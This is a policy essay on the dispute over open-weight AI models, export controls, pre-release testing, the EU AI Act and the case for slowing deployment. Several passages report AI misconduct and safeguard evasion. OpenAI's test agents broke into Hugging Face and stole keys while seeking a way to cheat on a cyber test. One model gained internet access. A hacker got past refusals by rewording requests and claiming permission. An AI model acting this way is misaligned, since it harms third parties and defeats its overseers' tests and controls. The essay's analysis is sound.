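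If one developer refuses to adopt the training measures that others use, the damage depends on how good its models are. If it is six months behind the others, their filtering keeps a new dangerous skill out of openly available models for about six months, which gives defenders time they can use. If it makes the best open model, as Moonshot has for much of 2026, the filtering delays nothing, because anyone who wants the missing knowledge will download that model instead. Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether a developer had kept a promise to take part. In principle, a developer could prove mathematically that it had left certain data out of training, but Casper and colleagues report that such a proof is still far too expensive for a large model.

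## The dispute over releasing the weights of capable models

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and some officials in the Trump administration soon suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, as Tech Policy Press recounts. Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on 24 July with Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Dario Amodei answered three days later in a post that Anthropic published. Neither side took an extreme position, since the signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

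Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the first weekend, CBS News counted more than 70 companies, and Microsoft's August copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 273 signatories. Many of them gain when open-weight models spread. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models and has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, another signatory, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Microsoft rents out computing power, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and Hugging Face distributes them. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, so their signatures are harder to explain by self-interest, though both also publish open models and gave up little by signing.

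Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with the free K3. The Axios article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei conceded that barring American firms from using Chinese models would shield US AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. The measures he prefers, such as chip controls and action against distillation, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

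The dispute predates these companies' current interests in it. In September 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI accepted that open release had served most software and most AI models well, but argued that some highly capable models might soon be too dangerous to publish. They wanted developers to seek the same benefits in other ways, such as gradual release and access for vetted researchers. A month later Mozilla organised a joint statement defending openness, signed by AI researchers including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. The signatories agreed that open models can be misused, but thought that closed ones can be too, and that hurried regulation would concentrate power in a few companies and make independent research harder. In 2023 both sides were mostly arguing about models that nobody had built yet, but by 2026 they could argue about existing ones such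 as K3 and GLM-5.3.

### Access and competition

The signatories' economic argument is that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training their own or paying a leading developer for every task. Many already do. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* puts Chinese models at about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers probably care more than most about using cheap models, so the share across the economy is likely to be lower. Large companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb has built Alibaba's models into its customer support, and the company behind the programming tool Cursor built its main model on one of Moonshot's, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. DoorDash, which signed the letter, has deployed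 several families of Chinese models.

Amodei agrees with most of this. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and accepts that they widen access and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He worries about the most capable models. The signatories themselves recommend using cheap, specialised models for routine work and saving the most capable ones for hard problems. A clinic writing appointment letters doesn't need a model that can attack a browser, so a rule that held back only the most dangerous weights would preserve much of the economic benefit.

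Limiting models' cyber skill would also affect ordinary software companies, because developers can't easily separate it from programming skill. Open weights can also come with conditions. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot first, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

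### Concentration of power

The signatories argue that if a few closed models do most of the world's AI work, each becomes a single point of failure and a few companies control critical technology. The worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 supports their argument. In an unpublished letter, the Commerce Department had required a licence only for access by foreigners. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. Of these models, Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

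France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned at the G7 summit that month that such a switch would damage the American AI companies and the economies that build on their models. Open weights protect people from losing the models they already have, but don't guarantee that they will get the next one. Only a few companies can afford to train a model like Kimi K3, and their governments can stop them from publishing it. On 16 October China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that 23 of them relate to AI. The thresholds for large models include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion), or a place in the world's top ten on certain leaderboards. China's Ministry of Commerce said the controls would not cover access through apps and APIs,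 so the draft could restrict downloadable weights but not hosted services.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters had to start registering covered transfers immediately, before the rules were final. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the interim system had not ended large open releases. Consultation on the permanent rules closed on 15 November.

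Amodei mainly fears a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds more powerful models than the United States has and uses them for permanent military superiority or repression. He writes that whether it publishes the weights is irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret. He is probably right, but this doesn't address the worry that a few American companies, or one American department, will control everyone else's access. The signatories don't mention China.

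### Outside scrutiny and safety research

With a closed model, outsiders can study only what the developer lets them see. The signatories argue that open weights let many researchers look for faults and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. Much of what is known about protecting open models comes from people who had the weights. For instance, researchers can't test whether a safeguard survives retraining unless they can retrain the model.

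Outsiders have also found faults that a developer might not have looked for or disclosed. The security company CrowdStrike, one of the first 25 signatories, found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Just Security, which reports the finding, uses it as an argument against Chinese models.

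Amodei doubts that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and thinks it at least as likely to make them harder to develop. The comparison with open-source software has two weaknesses. A programmer can see what is wrong with a faulty line of code by reading it, but nobody can do this with a model's billions of weights, so researchers have to find most faults by experiment. And when they find one, the developer can't correct the copies already in use.

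Being able to examine a model also doesn't mean that anyone will. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, before offering it. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, and leaves the evaluation to customers.

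Safety researchers could get part of the benefit of open weights without general release. A developer could let vetted researchers retrain a closed model on its own servers, or publish a smaller model of the same design. But results from small models don't always carry over to large ones, and a company that chooses its own examiners may leave out the most critical ones. Open release is a good way to guarantee independent research, but it is risky if the model is dangerous, because everyone else gets the model too.

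### Irreversibility

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but deny that this justifies a ban. Their opponents reply that releasing too early is a much worse mistake than releasing too late, because only publication is irreversible.

How much weight this deserves depends on what the developer could learn by waiting and on what other developers do meanwhile. A delay is worth its cost when

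p × q × (1 − r) × H > C,

where p is the chance that the model would cause serious harm, q the chance that tests during the delay would reveal this in time, r the chance that someone else causes the same harm anyway with a similar model, H the size of the harm, and C the value of the use that people lose during the delay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 1%, q is 50%, H is $10 billion and C is $20 million. If no similar model is on the way, r is zero and the left side is $50 million, so the developer should wait. If there is a 90% chance that a rival's model will do the same damage, r is 90% and the left side falls to $5 million, so the delay isn't worth it. Supporters of open release tend to assume that r is high. That is reasonable for a model that only matches those already available, but much less so for the best open-weight model, because nobody can download an equally good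 one.

In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China applied the argument to American dependence on Chinese models. They compared these models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They argued that a model may be harder to remove because people can rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The comparison works for companies that want a model out of their systems, but a removal programme would not reach criminals, who have no wish to remove it.

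### Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

The sharpest disagreement in the exchange is about security. The signatories write that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Amodei thinks wide access may well help attackers more than defenders.

The best-known case cited by defenders of releasing weights is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. When safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face from analyzing the log, it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attackers' data, including the stolen keys, did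 not have to leave the company.

The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing, and they had gone looking for information that would let them cheat on a cyber test. They ran on closed models, while the victim had help from an open-weight model.

The case is a good argument for giving defenders capable models, but a weaker one for giving them to everybody. The hosted models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and a provider can reduce that problem by vetting defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even with vetting, though, using a hosted model would have sent the stolen keys outside the company. A small company may also not think of registering until someone has broken in, though it may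 lack the hardware to run GLM-5.2 as well. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before they need it.

Defenders have also gained a lot from models that attackers could not download. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) quotes the browser's developers, who worked with Anthropic and used Claude Opus 4.6 to find and fix 22 security flaws. An early version of Mythos Preview then led to 271 more fixes in a single release. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights at the start, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still repairing them.

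Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which gave defenders a short head start. According to Axios, the company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, which is a lot to repair in two weeks.

Firefox also provides the clearest evidence of what attackers gain. In Epoch AI's October test, GLM-5.3 built attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and that its fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, including those on Z.ai's own service, although the researchers had described it as a security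 exercise.

The reported cost of about $1,000 per version covers only the attack itself, not the preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, so someone starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000, though perhaps much less than the researchers did. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about the same outlay. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second flaw that Mozilla hadn't known about, which it fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favour attackers overall.

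Even so, the study shows how quickly a restricted ability can become publicly available. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos had built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. The two tests had different designs, so their success rates aren't comparable, but by October anyone could download a model that did this kind of work.

There is less evidence of real attacks. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in September and October used an open-source attack tool running on a DeepSeek model. Axios mentions a finding by the security firm Dream that open-source AI agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the Taiwanese case may not have involved open weights.

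For software, the balance between attackers and defenders probably depends on how fast defenders can deliver repairs. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. If Mozilla publishes a fix the day after one update, users wait six days for the next. An attacker who needs the full 48 hours that Epoch AI allowed would still have four days to exploit the flaw. Mozilla could close most of that gap by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues suggest. A shipped fix permanently removes the flaw for every user who installs it. If models find old flaws faster than programmers write new ones, defenders could end up better off than before AI. The danger is greatest in the meantime, and for organisations that can't update quickly.

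### Why biology may be different

A software company can write a repair, copy it at almost no cost and send it to millions of computers within days, but nobody can do this for the human body. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but regulators didn't authorise the first vaccines to complete large trials until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between, and delivering the doses took much longer. Even if better AI eliminated the design stage, it would save only those few days.

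Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how slow even a well-run defence is. An outbreak grows while the defenders work. If cases double every five days, they grow about 2.6-fold in the week a browser maker needs for an update, and more than 2,000-fold in eight weeks.

Attackers in biology also face delays, since they need a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as information. Some defences, including good masks, better ventilation and checks on DNA orders, work against many diseases without anyone identifying the pathogen first. If governments invest in these, the advantage that Amodei fears will shrink. But none of them can spread as fast as a software update, so defenders would have to put them in place before a dangerous model comes out.

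Ordinary users also lose much less from restrictions on hazardous virology than from restrictions on knowledge of software flaws. Even someone who finds the signatories persuasive on cybersecurity can therefore reasonably set a stricter limit on biological skill than on cyber skill before publishing weights.

Amodei wants pre-release tests to settle whether access to a model favours attackers or defenders. Tests can show what a model can do for each side, but the answer also depends on how quickly hospitals will install updates or factories will produce a vaccine, which tests can't show.

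### What each policy would achieve

**Barring American firms from using Chinese models** would reduce their dependence on Chinese developers and their exposure to hidden faults in the models. It would do very little about misuse because, as Amodei points out, the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Just Security adds that a ban can't remove K3 from the machines that already have it. The government could legally stop American firms from hosting Chinese models by using its powers over foreign technology, which it used to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's products in 2024 and Chinese technology in connected cars in 2025.

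By early December 2026 the United States had not imposed a general ban on Chinese models. The proposals in Congress mostly concern the government's own systems. According to Zhou, the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would also cover models substantially derived from Chinese ones, which would be hard to enforce where nobody has recorded a model's origins. The House committees recommended a ban in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, which would leave most private firms free to use them.

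Chip controls slow the training of new models but have no effect on published ones. The United States has acted most firmly on them. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule intended to stop companies based in China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, and *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026) reports that some data centres already serving such customers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

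Moonshot may suffer most, since it rents much of its computing power abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the company's operations, who told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could become twelve or more if it lost all foreign access, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Such delays would give defenders more time but make users of open models wait longer for better ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but that a move to Chinese chips could later make the industry less vulnerable to such controls. An article in Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but no longer determine who leads in AI.

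Congress may go further. Negotiators have agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

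**Action against distillation** makes it more expensive to bring an open model up to the level of the closed ones. So far, most of this action has come from the companies. Anthropic's countermeasures include account bans, lower usage limits and a detection system that it says wrongly flags legitimate use less than 0.1% of the time. Zhou notes that Anthropic has urged other providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers will otherwise move to the least protected service. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare.

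The countermeasures show some sign of working. One of The Business Times' anonymous sources blamed them for part of the delay to Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. But Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that month instead, using a new design on an existing base, so the countermeasures have delayed its largest model without stopping its progress. The signatories and Amodei both favour targeted measures here, though the signatories want to be sure these don't restrict ordinary distillation.

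**Compulsory testing of open and closed models.** This is the only one of the four policies that involves checking directly whether a particular model is dangerous. Amodei would test every sufficiently capable model for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, wherever it comes from, and exempt weaker models such as those from universities and start-ups. Tech Policy Press takes a similar view, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but seeing no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

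The same test would affect open and closed models differently. If a closed model turns out to be good at building attacks, its developer can limit it to approved customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The developer of an open-weight model has to remove the ability or withhold the weights. More open models than closed ones would therefore fail to reach the public. That would benefit Anthropic commercially, but it follows from a real difference in risk.

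Testing need not take long. The American and British institutes published their joint results on K3 within days, and Just Security estimates that a robust American testing body would cost $60 million a year. It is harder to get all developers tested. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement, which he thinks possible for biological weapons because China would be at risk too. No US federal law required such tests in early December 2026. Just Security suggests starting with voluntary standards, which cloud companies and government buyers could later write into their contracts.

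### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act already contains binding rules that come close to Amodei's proposal. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and a description of its design, are exempt from the first two requirements. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that makes large users negotiate separate terms doesn't qualify, so Kimi K3 probably isn't exempt.

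The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act doesn't forbid publication, but it is unclear how developers can keep reducing the risks of copies they don't control.

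Training compute is also becoming a less reliable measure of how dangerous a model is. Kimi K2.5 is more capable than GPT-4 but took only about 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, but it would first have to notice and assess the model, perhaps after the weights are public.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. That could end access to a hosted chatbot across the EU, but it would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

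## The case for and against slowing wide deployment

Nobody can recall published weights, so many people would rather developers held powerful models back. They call this slowing down, which can mean four different measures. A developer can stop training more capable models while people keep using the existing ones. It can finish a model but delay the public release, as OpenAI did with the largest GPT-2. It can give access only to people it has approved. Or it can let anyone join but limit how many join at a time, as OpenAI did when it admitted 1,000 new users a week to DALL·E 2.

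Each measure leaves some risks untouched. A company that delays a release can still lose control of the model during its own tests. A pause in training doesn't affect criminals who already have a capable model. Approval lists and caps work only while the developer keeps the weights private.

### Marcus's trial of 100,000 people

In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, proposed that companies study a new system on 100,000 people before releasing it to 100 million. He took the idea from medicine. That February, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, he and Rempel Garner noted that drug makers start with small trials and move to larger ones only when regulators have seen enough evidence of safety. They wanted AI research to continue under rules while governments considered a pause on large-scale deployment.

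Marcus told TechCrunch in May that a company should run a trial, weigh the drawbacks against the benefits, run another trial, and release widely only if the benefits were larger. In June, he wrote in *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) that companies planning a large release should have to present a safety case, meaning an argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data. Small releases for research might need only a simple registration.

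Suppose a trial of 100,000 people finds no case of some serious harm. If the harm affects each user with probability p, the chance of seeing no case is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000. At 95% confidence, the trial rules out only rates higher than that. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, the harm would affect 3,000 of 100 million users.

The table shows what the trial would find at different true rates, assuming that researchers recognise every case.

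| True rate of harm | Expected cases in the trial | Chance of seeing none | Cases among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | practically zero | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 90% | 100 |

The bottom row could describe serious attackers. If one user in a million is planning something like a biological attack, the trial will probably include none of them, while the full release will reach about 100. A trial would need about 3 million people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. An attacker who did get into the trial could also wait for the general release before acting.

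Harms that also happen without chatbots are hard to spot for a different reason. Suppose 15 people in a trial of 100,000 would have a breakdown anyway, and the chatbot raises this to 18. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about four, so nobody would notice three more. Among 100 million users, the same increase would be 3,000 people. A trial also misses harm that comes from volume. If 100 million users would send a magazine 500 machine-written stories a month, 100,000 users would send one every two months, which wouldn't burden the editors.

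A trial of this size can find problems that ordinary users run into fairly often, such as bad medical advice or a chatbot that flatters people into poor decisions, but someone still has to act on the result. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, the chatbot threatened users and told a reporter to leave his wife. Rempel Garner and Marcus point out that similar incidents had occurred months before the launch. Small-scale use had revealed the fault, and Microsoft released the chatbot anyway. Marcus's proposal would have helped here mainly by giving someone outside the company the power to block the release.

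When attackers are rare, the safety case matters much more than the number of people in the trial, because experts can test how much a model would help an attacker even if none takes part.

The comparison with medicine has another weakness, which Stanford Medicine (2025) describes for AI tools used in hospitals. Unlike a pill, an AI tool can change after approval as it learns from new data, and it may work well in one hospital and badly in the next. Chatbots also change after release. The GPT-4o update that encouraged self-harm came long after the model's release, so a trial of the original version would not have caught it. Marcus partly anticipated this at a Senate hearing in May 2023, when he asked for an agency that could also monitor systems in use and recall faulty ones, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing*.

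### What the extra time is for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the best-known call to slow down, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Decoder lists Marcus among the signatories, along with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. Emad Mostaque also signed, seven months after his company, Stability AI, had released Stable Diffusion to the public.

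The signatories didn't ask anyone to withdraw ChatGPT or its existing clones. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the main hope was that competing companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely. The institute cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on rules at a conference in Asilomar. It also admitted that the necessary work would take longer than six months. MIT Technology Review (2023) noted half a year later that no pause had followed.

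Supporters of delay want time to test models, fix them and pass laws. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed a later appeal wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. A pause of fixed length doesn't guarantee better tests, though, since a company could spend it preparing its next model. *Coordinated Pausing* instead proposes that developers pause when a test finds a sufficiently dangerous ability. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should do so. This consensus is weaker than it seems, because those who agreed may differ on what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

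A delay of a few months may also be more useful now than it once was. One commenter on the later appeal wrote that pausing at GPT-2 for a year would have changed nothing, but that AI agents now speed up the best safety researchers so much that six more months might be decisive. The same agents also speed up work on more capable models, so a delay helps only if companies use the time for safety.

The case for legal delay rests on how slowly governments work. Rempel Garner and Marcus doubted that most governments had the agility or knowledge to keep up with AI. Opponents can reply that officials may waste the extra time, and Congress has passed no law requiring approval of new models in the nearly four years since. Some states have moved faster. In September 2026, the sponsors of three state laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State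 Assembly, 2026), which called that summer's break-ins by AI agents a warning shot and urged the laboratories to coordinate the pace of development.

### What waiting costs

A delay denies people whatever the new model would have done for them. Rempel Garner and Marcus rejected a complete ban on AI research because it might deprive humanity of advances in science and medicine. Investors would lose too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the share of the American stock market that depends on the success of AI at roughly 40%.

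When a company delays a model's wide release, users lose only the difference between the new model and the one they already have. The company can reduce that loss by withholding a single skill rather than the whole model. According to the website mythos.one, Anthropic's public Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to an older model, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with some of those restrictions lifted. Someone drafting a contract would have lost nothing under this arrangement, but a security researcher who was not a trusted partner would have lost a good deal.

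Another objection is that developers learn about faults from real use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate at the 2023 hearing that people should get experience with these systems while they were still weak and imperfect. This is a good argument against keeping a model in the laboratory until it seems perfect, but learning from use doesn't require going from a few testers to 100 million users at once. A developer can still learn from real use, and fewer people get hurt, if it lets in ten times as many people at each stage and stops at the first serious case. If 100,000 users produce no such case, the 95% limit allows about 30 among the next million, compared with 3,000 if the developer had let in 100 million. Each further stage without a case lowers the limit on the rate tenfold.

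Critics of a pause also warn that it would cause bigger jumps later. The *FAQ* of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, addresses whether one could backfire. If the computing available for training triples every year, and everyone stops training for two years while chipmakers carry on, the first model afterwards could use nine times as much computing as the last one before. The public would have to adjust all at once to changes it might otherwise have got used to gradually. Governments could prevent some of this by limiting chips as well as training, but that would be a much larger undertaking. Giving defenders early access would also soften the shock of a delayed release. Large jumps also happen without a pause. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skill, with a 90% interval of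 3 to 13 months.

The remaining objection to a delay is that a rival will release a similar model anyway. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up. That was reasonable then, but the best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best proprietary ones. If a clone of the withheld model will soon be available, a delay may achieve nothing. We can test this by comparing two releases made seven years apart.

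### GPT-2 and its replicas

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. According to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it used the time between releases to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

The delay did little to stop others from building similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several organisations able to build such models still held back their largest versions, including Hugging Face and the makers of Grover, a similar model from Seattle. But Grover's makers had published their code, and the two Brown University students adapted it to build a model of the same kind, which they then released. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that the ease of their work showed how many others could do it, and that large models were the best tool for detecting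 machine-written text.

During the nine months, OpenAI and its partners studied how GPT-2 might be misused. Partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's articles, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, though it had estimated that a practical detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but conceded that it couldn't know of every threat and that determined people could replicate a model without any release.

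This research was useful, but little of it protected anyone from the replica, and the model turned out not to be very dangerous. Although others had already published larger models, OpenAI completed the staged release because it wanted an example for the future. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the intention in MIT Technology Review but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted.

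A staged release can also fail before anyone replicates the model. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Mythos Preview and the time to patch

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted the owners of widely used software to fix its flaws before others had models as good at finding and exploiting them. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

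The number of users grew slowly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) describes adding about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, to the original 50 or so. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had the model at that point.

To see whether the head start helped, Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Some of the increase may come from funding rather than from the model, because Anthropic provided up to $100 million in free use and older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos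 Preview. Epoch AI found much stronger evidence of a leap in the model's ability to build attacks than in its ability to find flaws. That is an argument for restricting the model, since defenders mostly need to find flaws and only attackers need to exploit them in real attacks.

Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws. Suppose software makers can repair 1,500 of the 10,000 serious flaws a month, a rate invented for illustration. If rivals catch up after four months, 4,000 flaws will still be open, but if they take seven months, the makers will have repaired them all. The restriction can therefore help a lot or only a little, depending on how long rivals take to catch up.

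Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Epoch AI's estimate might have suggested a longer wait for open-weight models. Before the jump, AISI had measured them at 4 to 7 months behind. Adding the seven months by which Mythos Preview beat the trend gives 11 to 14 months, or March to June 2027. Open-weight models seem to have been quicker. By early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro's reported score on ExploitBench was close to what the best American models had averaged in July. One public test can't show that it equals Mythos Preview, but the head start on this skill may have lasted only about seven months.

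In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, security writer Tom Uren (2026) argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle, and that governments should instead prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He describes a fairly unskilled hacker in Addis Ababa who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. The models objected ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time the hacker reworded the request and said he had permission.

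Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing who is asking and why. He is right, but that is also a reason to give access only to customers the company has checked. Strengthening defences is also compatible with delay, because defenders need time to do it.

The objection that clones make delay pointless is stronger for GPT-2 than for Mythos Preview, because there was little for anyone to repair during GPT-2's delay, while every flaw that Anthropic's partners fixed stays fixed, whatever models come out later. The public's gain also depended on which partners Anthropic chose. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly because testers picked by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

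### From Pacing the Frontier to the bills in Congress

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatories according to Willison. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace that work. They did not ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't want one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

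The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. It's unclear whether the rest disagreed or never saw the statement. Some critics saw in it the beginnings of international tyranny, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it understated the danger of extinction. The statement is mainly about training, so even if the government did everything the signatories ask, companies could still release today's models as widely as they liked.

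OpenAI has since paused some of its own work. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, and from 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These pauses show that a leading company can stop some work on its own for a week or two, but not that it could sustain a six-month pause.

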